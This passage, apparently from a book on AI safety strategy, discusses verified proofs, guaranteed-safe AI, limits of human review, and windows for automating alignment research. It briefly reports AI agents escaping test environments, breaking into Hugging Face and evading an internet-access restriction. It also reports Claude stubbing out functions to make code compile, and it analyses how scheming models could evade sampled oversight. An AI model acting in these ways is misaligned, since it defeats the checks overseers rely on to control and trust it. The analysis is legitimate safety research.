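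OpenAI announced three more results on 26 October. Two came with Lean proofs. One of these concerns how waves focus, and the other contradicts a widely used assumption about how fast computers can solve certain problems. The third is a 1,147-page argument about the foundations of quantum physics, which has no formal proof, so someone has to read it all to check it. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that five physicists are holding it back until they are convinced it is correct.

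### A valid proof beside a different paper

OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result shows that people can trust a theorem even if they can't trust the explanation that comes with it. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million to anyone who settled whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down. In September, OpenAI claimed in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) that it can. About 10,000 agents worked on the problem for 88 hours. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* reports that another model then spent 17 hours formalising the result in Lean.

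OpenAI published the Lean proof and a paper in ordinary mathematical language. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) found that the two contain different arguments. In one place, OpenAI's paper bounds a quantity using four extra derivatives (rates of change) of a function, while the closest Lean result needs five. The Lean result is weaker, so it doesn't support the paper's claim there.

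They use a simpler example to show how this can happen. Let $p(x)=x^3-x^2-x+1$, and suppose someone wants to prove that $p(x)\ge 0$ whenever $x\ge -1$. Their deliberately bad proof factorises $p(x)$ as $(x-1)(x+1)^2$. This is wrong, because at $x=0$ the polynomial equals 1 and the factorisation equals −1. They asked a chatbot to turn this argument into Lean, and it returned a valid proof based on the correct factorisation, $(x-1)^2(x+1)$. The Lean proof established the theorem, but the argument the chatbot had been asked to check was still wrong.

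Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that OpenAI's paper is mistaken. Hindustan Times reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. The claim has held up so far, although the Clay Institute had not accepted it when OpenAI announced it.

It also matters what the theorem covers. Mint's *What is Navier-Stokes problem?* reports that the result confirms statements C and D of the official problem. Those statements allow a smooth outside force on the fluid, so proving them doesn't necessarily settle whether a fluid can break down without one. Either answer could win the prize, but a physicist might care about the difference.

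In safety work, developers would have to rely only on the statement that the checker confirmed. If an AI supplied a verified theorem about a training method along with a clear essay on why the method works, the proof wouldn't show that the essay was correct. Developers would need a correct explanation to adapt the method to a new system.

### What verified software costs

Formal proof used to take far too much work for most software. The best-known example is seL4, the core of an operating system, which controls what other programs on a computer may do. In 2009, Gerwin Klein and his colleagues announced a roughly 200,000-line proof that its 8,700 lines of C code met their specification. Designing and writing seL4 took about 2.2 person-years, and proving it correct took about 20, including building tools.

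The seL4 proof seems to have been useful. In a project for DARPA, professional attackers who already controlled one part of an unmanned helicopter's computer couldn't use it to take over the flight controls, which seL4 kept separate. But the proof depended on the hardware working as described. In 2018, researchers revealed that many processors leak secrets through tiny differences in timing, which seL4's proofs did not cover.

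AI has made the proofs themselves much easier to produce. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc and colleagues, 2025) gave language models more than 12,000 formal specifications and asked them to write programs and prove that the programs met the specifications. The models succeeded on 82 per cent of the tasks in Dafny, a language whose tools fill in many proof steps automatically, but only 27 per cent of those in Lean. On an easier task, where models only had to complete the proof of an existing Dafny program, the best result had risen from 68 to 96 per cent in about a year.

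Those models are now old, and newer systems do mathematical work that once took teams of people many years. Thomas Hales and his colleagues finished formalising a proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the best way to stack spheres, in 2014, after about 20 person-years of work. OpenAI formalised each of its two October proofs by the day after its models found it, according to Dir.bg's *OpenAI твърди, че AI модели са решили трудни задачи в математиката*. Lean's public leaderboard credits one system, Axiom Prover, with solving 264 hard formalisation problems. This progress probably helps with software too, but most benchmark tasks are short, while a long program has many parts that depend on one another.

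Formalising a proof can still be a big job. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* describes an 18-page proof by an OpenAI model that grew to 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because it relied on a deep result that nobody had formalised yet. People don't have to read those lines, but they do have to read the specification, which can be long and subtle for a large program. Even on small programs, the best model in the 2025 benchmark VERINA wrote a correct and complete specification only about half the time. As AI takes over the proofs, checking specifications is likely to become a larger share of the human work.

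### A world model, a specification and a verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, proposes extending this kind of guarantee from programs to an AI's effects on the world. The proposal has three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A *safety specification* says which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* produces a proof, which others can check, that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. Because many real processes are uncertain, the proof might establish only an upper limit on the probability of harm.

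Consider an AI that drives a cart around a warehouse. The world model might include the cart's stopping distance,

$$d=vt+\frac{v^2}{2b}$$

where $v$ is its speed, $t$ is the delay before it brakes and $b$ is how quickly the brakes slow it. At 2 metres per second, with a delay of half a second and $b=2$ metres per second squared, the cart needs 2 metres to stop. The specification might be that it never hits a shelf. The verifier could then prove that the cart is safe if it always brakes when a shelf is 2 metres away.

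This example has both weaknesses that matter. First, a cart that never moves would meet the specification, so the warehouse also has to require deliveries. Second, the proof relies on an assumed value of $b$. If the floor is wet and $b$ falls to 1, the cart needs 3 metres to stop and hits the shelf, even though the proof contains no error.

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set aside £59 million to develop this approach in a programme called Safeguarded AI. It originally planned to build mathematical tools for writing world models and specifications, train AI to use them, and test the results in areas such as electricity grids. ARIA has since focused more on the tools and less on training AI. Nobody appears to have produced a guarantee of this kind for a general-purpose AI.

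### Can anyone specify "harmless"?

Critics say the plan fails at these two points. Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs are about symbols, and that people can't model the physical world accurately enough for proofs to give strong guarantees about real dangers. Nobody can write down everything that counts as harm, either. If a chatbot explains how a disease spreads, the harm depends on who is asking and what they do next.

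One reply is to use a range of world models and prove safety in the worst case. The warehouse could assume that $b$ lies anywhere between 1 and 2 and make the cart brake at 3 metres. Engineers design bridges similarly, without predicting the path of every lorry. The approach works as long as the range includes what actually happens. If the range is too wide, the only system that can be proved safe may be one that does nothing useful.

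Developers can also watch for evidence that the world model is wrong. If the cart slows less than any of the models allow, a simpler controller could take over and stop it. That would help with a wet floor, but not with a plan whose harmful effects appear only after it is too late to stop them.

A third reply is that nobody has to specify "harmless" in full. An AI that controls an electricity grid could have a narrow specification, covering voltages, equipment limits and power cuts, and no ability to do anything else. This seems to me the most convincing reply for today's specialised systems, but it doesn't cover an AI that writes emails, hires people and does research. A narrow specification for one system also doesn't stop somebody else from running an unverified one.

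AI could help to write better models and specifications, but people would still have to judge them. The reason is a simple inequality:

$$P(\text{harm})\le P(\text{harm if the world model holds})+P(\text{the world model fails})$$

If a proof limits the risk to one in a million assuming its model of the world is right, but that model has a 2 per cent chance of being wrong in some important way, the total risk can only be guaranteed to stay below about 2 per cent. A better proof would hardly change that. So guaranteed safe AI still needs people to endorse the model and the specification, though not the AI's methods. This is an improvement when the model and specification are short enough for people to examine.

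### Chess endings and honest models

The chess endgame tables mentioned earlier show that people can check even a huge set of results without an explanation of them. The largest complete tables cover every position with up to seven pieces, more than 400 trillion positions. A program builds them by starting from every checkmate and working backwards. A position is winning if at least one move leads to a position the opponent loses, and lost if every move leads to a position the opponent wins. Anyone with enough computing power can check each entry against the positions one move away.

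Some of the wins take more than 500 moves, and grandmasters can't explain most of them. They don't need to explain a win to know it is one, because the rules of chess define winning exactly and the table covers every case. The specification still needs care, because under tournament rules a player can claim a draw after 50 moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move. A table that omits this rule will list some drawn positions as wins.

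The main obstacle to proving that a model is honest is that nobody can yet write the claim as a specification. An honest model doesn't assert what it believes to be false, so the specification would have to define "believes" in terms of the billions of numbers inside the model. A language model can also receive far more possible prompts than there are chess positions, but that is a smaller obstacle, since a proof about sorting covers infinitely many lists. Tests on sample questions can't establish that a model is honest, because a scheming model could pass them.

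In 2017, Guy Katz and his colleagues proved some properties of small neural networks, each with only 300 internal units, designed to help aircraft avoid collisions. For example, they proved that a network wouldn't report "clear of conflict" in certain situations where another aircraft was straight ahead and approaching. Because the inputs were quantities such as distance, angle and speed, the researchers could say exactly which situations were dangerous. Nobody has a comparable description of all the situations in which a chatbot might deceive someone.

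### Which safety work can people check?

Engineers can often confirm that a system is dangerous, but not that it is safe. If a model breaks out of a test environment, they can use their logs to confirm that it did. If it doesn't break out, it may have lacked the ability, time or motive to do so. The table applies this distinction to the main kinds of safety work.

| Work | What people can check | What they still have to judge |
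|---|---|---|
| Theorems about AI | The conclusion follows from the assumptions | Whether real systems satisfy the assumptions |
| Secure software, including environments that contain AI | The code meets its specification | Whether the specification and the model of the hardware leave a way out |
| AI that controls a machine or a grid | It stays within set limits in the world model | Whether the world model covers real conditions |
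| Tests for dangerous abilities | A model did something dangerous | Whether a model that failed could have succeeded |
| Training against bad behaviour | Scores improve on hidden tests | Whether the improvement lasts in new situations |
| Honesty and hidden motives | A particular statement was a lie, if records show what the model knew | How the model will behave everywhere else |

AI could most safely use methods that nobody understands in the cases in the first three rows. Yudkowsky's claim that people can't check any output powerful enough to end the danger is more plausible for the last row, and for any plan that depends on it.

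Endorsable AI could use proof checkers too. MONA allows a reward for what happens within a single step, as with the programs in its coding experiment, so developers could reward an AI for each small theorem whose proof Lean accepts. The AI could find the proof by any method, while overseers judged whether the theorem was worth proving and correctly stated.

But a checker examines only the finished proof, and an AI can do harm while searching for one, as the agents that escaped their test environments did. Developers who let an AI search by any means would therefore need to contain it well, and AI can now help verify containment software.

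## Can speed and numbers make up for the limit?

Limiting AI to methods people can endorse restricts what it does, but not how fast it works or how many copies work at once. By applying ordinary methods quickly enough, AI could produce more than any human organisation. The extra output would help a great deal with safety problems that people can split into parts and whose results they can check with little effort. It would help much less with problems that need a new idea, or where people have to read the work carefully, because they read no faster than before.

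### Faster, more numerous or better

In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes three ways a mind could surpass ours. According to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, a *speed superintelligence* does what a person can do, but faster. A *collective superintelligence* consists of many smaller minds and does best on tasks they can divide among themselves. A *quality superintelligence* can do intellectual work that people can't do in practice.

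The endorsement limit mainly restricts the quality of an AI's work. If an AI works 50 times as fast as an engineer and never does anything the engineer wouldn't approve, it does 2,000 hours of work in a 40-hour week, about as much as the engineer does in a year. A thousand copies do a thousand person-years of work in that week, which is 50 times the labour that went into proving seL4 correct. But they wouldn't finish 50 such proofs in the week if each part of a proof had to wait for the one before.

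For this reason, speed is usually more useful than numbers. In the reading group's example, someone who works ten times as fast finds a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching in parallel find it only a little sooner than one would. Groups also spend time communicating. But developers can add copies just by renting more chips, which may be easier than making each copy faster.

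Bostrom argues that each kind of superintelligence could eventually create the other two. A fast AI might do decades of research and then design a much cleverer one. But designing a cleverer AI doesn't get around the endorsement limit. If that AI used strategies people couldn't recognise as good, its developers would face the problem the limit was meant to avoid.

### People set the ceiling

Let $h$ be the share of a project, measured in working time, that people still have to do at their own speed, mostly reviewing. If AI does the rest $s$ times faster, the whole project speeds up by

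$$\frac{1}{h+\dfrac{1-h}{s}}$$

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If a project needs 100 days of human work, 20 of them for review, AI that is 50 times faster does the other 80 days' work in 1.6 days. With the 20 days of review, the project takes 21.6 days, which is about 4.6 times faster.

| Share people must do | AI 10 times faster | AI 50 times faster | AI 1,000 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
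| 20% | 3.6 | 4.6 | 5.0 |
| 5% | 6.9 | 14.5 | 19.6 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 33.6 | 91.0 |

If people must do a share $h$ of the work, the overall speed-up stays below $1/h$, however fast the AI gets. When that share is 20 per cent, replacing an AI that is 50 times faster than people with one that is 1,000 times faster adds little to the overall speed-up. Keeping the slower AI and cutting people's share to 5 per cent roughly triples it. Once AI is fast, developers therefore gain more by making its work quicker to judge than by making it faster still.

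Adding reviewers helps if they can divide the work. Four people could do the 20 days of review in five days if all four understood the project. But they couldn't speed up a clinical trial or a long training run, and $h$ has to include that waiting too.

### Reading only a sample

Process-based supervision doesn't require people to read everything. In Byrnes's lidar example, overseers pick printouts at random. This can work in training because the AI doesn't know which steps they will score, so it has a reason to make every step look good.

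Suppose people review a quarter of what they otherwise would, and AI reviewers read the rest 50 times as fast. People then spend five days on review instead of 20, which lowers $h$ to 0.05 and raises the speed-up to about 14.5.

Overseers who read only a sample of an AI's steps give up assurance about any particular step. If they read one step in 20, they have a 95 per cent chance of missing a single disastrous one. They are much more likely to catch a bad habit. If the AI repeats it 60 times, they have about a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. Sampling is therefore a good way to learn what an AI usually does, but it is a poor defence against a hostile AI that waits for one opportunity. Overseers could read every step that is hard to undo, such as a payment or a change to who has access to a system, and sample the rest, but they would need to know which steps those are.

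Sampling also saves less time than it seems to, because a reviewer who reads only some of the steps doesn't know what happened in the others. If she has to reconstruct half the project to judge a question about bolts, as Byrnes fears, then reviewing a quarter of the steps will take much more than a quarter of the time needed to review them all.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes sampling whole pieces of research instead. An independent auditor would choose one, such as a change to how a company trains its models, and ask the people responsible to explain its design, code and results without AI help. If they couldn't, they would have to stop work on it until they could. A unit whose people failed repeatedly would lose its permission to release anything.

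This would give staff a strong reason to understand what they approve. But Bodkin and colleagues don't expect staff to explain why a model behaves as it does beyond what the industry already knows, so a team could pass the audit without knowing whether the model was safe. That is often the most important question in alignment.

Bodkin and colleagues think the volume of AI's work will overwhelm people long before its difficulty does. They quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore." They also cite randomised experiments in which developers who learned a new programming library with AI's help understood it less well and were worse at reading and debugging code. If reviewers lose skills this way, the limit on what they can endorse could fall just as AI gives them more to judge.

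### A company that doubled its output

Programming provides the best evidence so far of what happens when AI speeds up only part of a job. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to double their completed pull requests within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program that colleagues normally review before accepting.

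At one company, the average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. Some of the increase came from company-wide trends. He et al. compared the change in developers' output after they adopted AI with the change among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. Their preferred estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46. Even this figure is uncertain, because developers chose when to start using AI. The company also had unusually good conditions, including unlimited budgets for AI tools.

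The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so the developers didn't simply split their work into smaller pieces to meet the target. Feature and bug-fix work also grew faster than routine maintenance.

Review changed much more than one would expect from the target. The company's total pull requests rose to 3.1 times their earlier number, but the number of people reviewing them rose to only 1.5 times. The share that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share that a human reviewer commented on fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. AI reviewers covered 84 per cent by the end, up from about 19.

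These figures imply that the number of pull requests with a written human comment rose only about 1.7-fold. If the company had still required such comments on 39 per cent of pull requests, and its reviewers had commented on no more than they did, its output could have grown only 1.7-fold instead of 3.1-fold. A large part of the growth therefore depended on people looking less closely.

He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden drop in quality. Developers didn't reverse a larger share of changes, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. This suggests that some changes had been getting more review than they needed. But these measures can miss damage that builds up slowly, and a hidden flaw in safety software might do no harm until someone exploited it.

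Volunteers seem to be making a similar trade. *On Autopilot?* (2026), a study of open-source projects, finds that people closed most AI-assisted pull requests without any explicit review. Contributors with little responsibility for the code got theirs approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did.

### More code, slightly more software

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) measured how much of the extra work reached users. The study covered more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier.

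After adopting every kind of AI tool, including agents that work alone, developers wrote about 17 times as many lines of code. They made 2.8 times as many commits (saved sets of changes), but worked on only 1.5 times as many projects and published 1.3 times as many releases. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to people still having to review code and prepare it for release.

They estimate an *elasticity of substitution* of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort. This number describes how easily one can replace the other, and at zero, extra code would be useless without extra human effort. A simplified version of their model shows what 0.25 implies. Let $C$ be the amount of code and $H$ the human effort that follows, both equal to 1 at the start and equally important. Finished output is then

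$$Y=\left(\tfrac12 C^{-3}+\tfrac12 H^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}$$

The exponent comes from $(0.25-1)/0.25=-3$. If code doubles while human effort stays the same, output rises 21 per cent. Even with infinite code, output rises only 26 per cent. The equal weights are made up for this example. The full model repeats this calculation over several stages, but its output also has a ceiling that depends on people.

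Even the number of releases may overstate the benefit. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps after mid-2025, but no increase in how much people used new apps in the first three months after release, in any of the four marketplaces they examined. The extra apps may have been poor, or people may not have found them yet. Alignment research could have the same problem, since even many new training methods wouldn't reduce risk if companies didn't adopt them.

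Ordinary companies can raise the ceiling by letting AI do the later stages too. This is harder with endorsable AI, because its safety comes from human judgement. An AI reviewer can find mistakes and prepare explanations, but if people approve whatever it approves, the system learns to satisfy the AI reviewer instead of people.

### A million lines in eleven days

Some projects need very little human review because people have already said exactly what the result must do. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes translating Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, from another programming language into Rust. Sumner wanted to use Rust because many common memory errors prevent a Rust program from compiling.

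About 64 copies of Claude worked at a time. They wrote more than a million lines in 11 days for about $165,000. Sumner thinks three engineers would have needed a year. If he is right, the project went about 33 times faster, so by the formula above, at most 3 per cent of the work was done at human speed.

This was possible because the old program came with tests that made more than a million checks and didn't depend on the language Bun was written in. Claude could translate a file, run the tests and fix whatever failed. Nobody had to study the new code to find out whether it did the same things as the old code in the cases the tests covered.

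The tests didn't completely replace review. Two other copies of Claude looked for faults in every change, and Sumner himself compared much of the new code with the old. When he asked for code that would compile, Claude began replacing broken functions with empty ones, so he changed the instructions to make the AI reviewers reject such workarounds. At least 19 new faults still got through. In one, a necessary operation was inside a safety check, and Rust removed both from the released version.

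Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, and his estimate of the labour saved is a guess. But the program is in use. The software developer Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust files in his installed copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool.

Translating a program file by file is about as easy to endorse as a plan can be. Engineers understood how to do it but had avoided it because it would have taken too long. Much of the world's insecure software needs similar work, since many serious flaws are memory errors that Rust would prevent. AI limited to endorsable methods could do a lot of this where good tests exist. Where they don't, it could write them first, though people would have to check that the tests described what the software should do. Alignment researchers have no equivalent check, because there is no earlier superintelligence whose behaviour a new one should match.

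### Is this just good management?

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a plan that depended heavily on AI labour. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) promised a new team led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, 20 per cent of the computing power the company had secured, and a solution within four years to the problem of steering AI much smarter than people. According to the podcast interview *AXRP Episode 24 Superalignment with Jan Leike*, the plan was to build a trustworthy AI that could do alignment research at about human level, then use it to solve the rest of the problem. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, after both leaders had left.

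In *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz doubted that OpenAI's plan made the hard parts easier. He thought requiring supervisors to understand everything an AI did would be a "huge alignment tax". Judging only by results would gain a lot, but he called it a well-known way to lose control. He found some hope in how people already run organisations. Managers who insist on understanding their staff's work impose the same tax, and he thought it plausibly prevented many of the most able people from producing most of what they could. People often accept this because they think the alternative is worse, so they might do the same with AI.

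Byrnes replied that this understated the problem, because he had never heard of a manager and an employee who worked the way process-based supervision is supposed to. He explained why in *Thoughts on "Process-Based Supervision"*, using the example of an employee who cares only how her emails look to her boss. Another commenter suggested that marking mathematics might be a better comparison, since students have to show their work.

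Mowshowitz and Byrnes are partly addressing different questions. Mowshowitz's comparison shows that people will sometimes give up a lot to keep control, but not how much work a process-supervised AI would get done. Real managers don't follow every step, and they rely on employees who want the project to succeed, learn from what happens and build a reputation. Training on approval alone removes much of this, although a language model may already have learned good working habits from human text.

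The company that He and colleagues studied also gives a reason to doubt that organisations will keep taking the time to understand changes before approving them. People there had more changes to approve than they could read, and the company had set a target for completing them. Under that pressure, people could stop trying to understand the changes without anyone deciding that understanding was worthless.

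### Problems that wait for an idea

More researchers don't produce proportionally more discoveries. The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb estimated in 2020 that keeping up the regular doubling of computer chip density took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. Economists often assume that research output grows with the number of researchers raised to a power below 1, because people duplicate one another's work. If the power were 0.5, a hundred times as many researchers would produce only ten times as much.

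Commenters on *Superintelligence 5* disagreed about the cause. One thought a scientific community could pay attention to only so many discoveries, however many people worked in it. Another thought earlier scientists had already made the easy discoveries. He had worked on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, and recalled that the first experiments were fairly simple, while later ones required stacking several flawless sheets and attaching wires in exact places. Nobody in the discussion had evidence that could settle the question.

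AI labour could help with either problem, by reading everything or by running many difficult experiments. It fits some alignment work very well, because the copies can work independently and people can often confirm what they find. A thousand copies can try a thousand ways to make a model misbehave, repeat published experiments, or test a training method on many models.

Running more copies of a model may help less with working out what it means for an AI to be honest, or why its goals should stay the same as it grows more capable. If each independent attempt had a one-in-a-million chance of finding the right idea, a million attempts would have about a 63 per cent chance. But copies of the same model tend to produce similar ideas, so a million copies may amount to far fewer independent attempts. If the model would never produce the right idea, more copies don't help at all. Reviewers must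 also recognise the idea among all the others, as the selection arithmetic showed.

For decades, for example, doctors blamed most stomach ulcers on stress and acid. In the early 1980s, Barry Marshall and Robin Warren argued that a bacterium caused them, and many specialists didn't believe it. More doctors treating ulcers in the usual way wouldn't have corrected the mistake. Yet the idea was easy to understand and possible to test, and Marshall drank a culture of the bacteria to show that they could make a healthy person ill.

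Cheap labour can help with ideas like this because overseers can endorse testing an idea even if they doubt it will work. If a successful idea would be worth $1 million and a test costs $10,000, the test is worth running only if the idea has at least a 1 per cent chance of working. If AI cuts the cost to $200, a chance of one in 5,000 is enough. An overseer could then sensibly approve thousands of tests of ideas that she expected to fail.

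People would still have to check the ideas that pass a test. If one idea in 5,000 works, and the test wrongly passes 1 per cent of the others, about 50 bad ideas will pass along with the good one. People can study 51 ideas much more easily than 5,000. But they can narrow the list this way only where a safe test exists, and there is none for the loyalty of a vastly smarter AI.

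## How long would endorsable AI have to suffice, and what would follow it?

AI limited to methods humans can endorse only has to be good enough until the transition is over. How long that takes depends partly on how soon the most capable AI in the world becomes dangerous, and one careful developer can't control that.

### Useful but not yet overpowering

Carlsmith calls the most valuable part of this period the "AI for AI safety sweet spot", the range of capability in which AI could help enormously with safety but couldn't take over the world, given the countermeasures people have in place. He thinks it is especially important to slow down in this range.

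Carlsmith (2025), in *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment*, describes two feedback loops that define a window for using AI to make later AI safer. In one, AI speeds up the work of building more capable AI. In the other, more capable AI helps people align, test and govern the next systems. The window opens when AI becomes good enough for the second loop to matter, and closes when the first loop produces an AI that could defeat every countermeasure. Better defences, including patching software and disconnecting old servers, keep the window open longer.

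Carlsmith expects the window to exist, because an AI that could take over the world could presumably also do alignment research as well as top experts. Somebody should therefore have very useful AI at least shortly before anybody loses control. But this argument is about the most capable AI, and an endorsable system might become useful later. If unrestricted AI becomes useful at time $t_u$ and overpowering at time $t_o$, and the endorsement limit delays usefulness by $d$, then endorsable AI has

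$$t_o-(t_u+d)$$

in which to do its work. If unrestricted AI took 24 months to go from useful to overpowering and the limit cost 6 months, 18 months would be left. If the limit kept an AI below the useful level altogether, it would have no window at all. The experiments so far don't show how large $d$ is.

The delay doesn't change $t_o$, because an unrestricted system built by someone else would close the window for everyone. Every leading developer would have to accept the limit for it to postpone the danger.

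The main objection is that developers would find it hard to stop at this level. An AI that can do alignment research can probably also do the research that makes AI more powerful, so its owner would have the means and a reason to continue. Nobody would know exactly where the window ended. The jump between OpenAI models on AISI's hardest network was so sudden that a developer who had planned to stop just short of that ability would have had little warning.

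In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith prefers requiring developers to meet a safety standard before each new level of capability, rather than relying on one perfectly timed stop. The standard could be revised if unapproved projects were catching up. If the levels were close together, a mistake about the edge of the window would be less likely to be fatal.

### What a four-month lead is worth

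A developer that is ahead can slow down on its own until its competitors catch up, which Carlsmith calls "burning a lead". It could also stay slow after they pass it. That would free more of its resources for safety research that everyone could use, but the least cautious developers would then have the most powerful AI.

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models were about four months behind the leading models. If a leading developer used those four months for safety research, and AI made the research 4.6 times faster, as in the earlier example where people did 20 per cent of the work, the developer would get about 18 months of work done. If people did 5 per cent of the work, the research would be 14.5 times faster and the developer would get 58 months of work done. OpenAI gave its Superalignment team four years, so 58 months of work would cover that whole plan, while 18 months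 would cover less than half of it.

Unfortunately, competitors can use AI too. If their progress doubles in speed, they close a four-month gap in two months. The endorsement limit may also have cost the developer part of its lead already. Let $L$ be the lead at the old pace of progress, $g$ the factor by which competitors have sped up, $d$ the time lost to the limit, and $S$ the speed-up in safety research. The amount of work the developer can do is then

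$$W=S\left(\frac{L}{g}-d\right)$$

The values of $g$ and $d$ in the table are invented.

| Situation | Months of lead left | Months of work if $S=4.6$ | Months of work if $S=14.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitors keep their old pace and the limit costs nothing | 4 | 18.4 | 58 |
| Competitors go twice as fast | 2 | 9.2 | 29 |
| They go twice as fast and the limit costs one month | 1 | 4.6 | 14.5 |
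| They go four times as fast and the limit costs one month | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Even the first row is optimistic for most developers. Epoch compared the leading models with models that anyone can download, but the nearest competitor is usually another company with a closed model, which may be only weeks behind. The calculation also measures only labour, and fifty-eight months of work might not produce the idea a developer needs. A developer who does find a better training method still needs time to use it.

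The pressure to weaken human approval starts well before a competitor overtakes the company. Managers who see their lead shrinking can have overseers approve longer steps, or ask reviewers to read less. Either change would make the system more competitive, and the company could still say that it uses human approval.

### How quickly is AI taking over AI research?

Anthropic estimates that Claude, under human supervision, led less than 1 per cent of the company's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26 per cent in August. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, so they warrant some caution.

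The company found no sustained doubling in the pace of progress, which isn't surprising. If Claude did 26 per cent of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, progress would be about 1.35 times as fast ($1/0.74$). Claude's share would have to reach half for the pace to double. This calculation is rough, because people still supervise the work Claude leads, and Claude also helps with the work people lead. Another rise as large as the last one would take Claude's share past half by February 2027, but two measurements aren't enough to establish a trend.

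OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, estimated about a 30 per cent chance that an AI would build its own successor without human involvement by 2027, and roughly a 60 per cent chance by the end of 2028. Both companies benefit commercially from seeming close to such a breakthrough, but they also know their own research best.

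Other forecasters give much later dates. In July, users of the forecasting site Metaculus expected the first general AI system in October 2032. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed experts in the spring, and their median date for AGI was 2050, assuming it arrives this century. Part of the difference comes from definitions, since the institute asked about AI that outperforms nearly all professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. An AI could automate AI research long before it met that definition. The institute thinks recent results suggest that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

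For someone planning to use endorsable AI, the early dates matter more than their probability alone would suggest, because developers who prepare for danger in 2050 may not get another chance if it comes in 2028. Preparing for 2028 would mean doing some work too soon if the danger came in 2050.

### Pauses that lasted weeks

Companies stopped some work in 2026. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, OpenAI paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, after an agent got around a restriction on internet access, OpenAI announced a wider pause in training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. It also shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. By the end of the year AISI had tested GPT-6.2 Astra,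 so OpenAI had evidently resumed development.

These pauses show that a company can stop without a treaty when something has clearly gone wrong. But two weeks is about an eighth of a four-month lead, and even at 14.5 times human speed it amounts to less than seven months of safety work. Each company also decided for itself when to resume, and its competitors had no obligation to wait.

Some of the industry's leaders now want a more general slowdown. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued in *The Adolescence of Technology* that much stronger action would need stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger. In September 2026, after the summer's incidents, he wrote that the industry must "pace the frontier". He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that companies coordinate their pace, and that governments cooperate. Anthropic committed to the outside evaluators,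 and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. Evaluators might find that a company should stop, but only coordination between companies and cooperation by governments would stop its competitors too.

Others disagree about whether anyone should slow AI development. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, implied in September that the industry didn't need to slow down together. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that two months later his chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, warned against a "handover" of society to AI. Democratic congresswoman Yassamin Ansari shared Wang's essay and called for an urgent pause and a ban on superintelligence. President Trump calls AI "almost completely good" and opposes international regulation that would "control or stifle" it, although he also says people have to watch it.

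### Is racing always the better choice?

Carlsmith thinks the AI race may be more like a stag hunt than the prisoner's dilemma people often compare it to. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, but in a stag hunt, each side wants to cooperate if it expects the other to. In his example, a country puts the chance of extinction at 50 per cent if it builds superintelligence first, 60 per cent if its rival does, and 10 per cent if neither rushes.

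The country's best choice also depends on how much it values each kind of survival. Suppose, using invented values, that it values a world it leads at 1, a world its rival leads at 0.5, a shared world at 0.75 and extinction at 0. Suppose too that if both rush, each is equally likely to finish first. The table shows the expected value to the country.

| | Rival goes slowly | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
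| Country goes slowly | $0.9\times0.75\approx0.68$ | $0.4\times0.5=0.20$ |
| Country rushes | $0.5\times1=0.50$ | $0.5\times0.50+0.5\times0.20=0.35$ |

The country should do what its rival does, whether that is going slowly or rushing. If the rival sees the situation the same way, both could end up going slowly or both could end up rushing, and believing that the other side will cheat can be enough to start a race. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that a pact can work without trust if it has shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. She is right in this example, because a country only needs good reason to think that its rival is going slowly.

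The example also requires governments to believe that the danger is real, and inspections can't give them that belief. A government that puts the risk of extinction at 5 per cent in every case values rushing alone at 0.95 and a shared slowdown at about 0.71, so it would rush even if inspectors proved that its rival had stopped.

### Counting chips and watching them work

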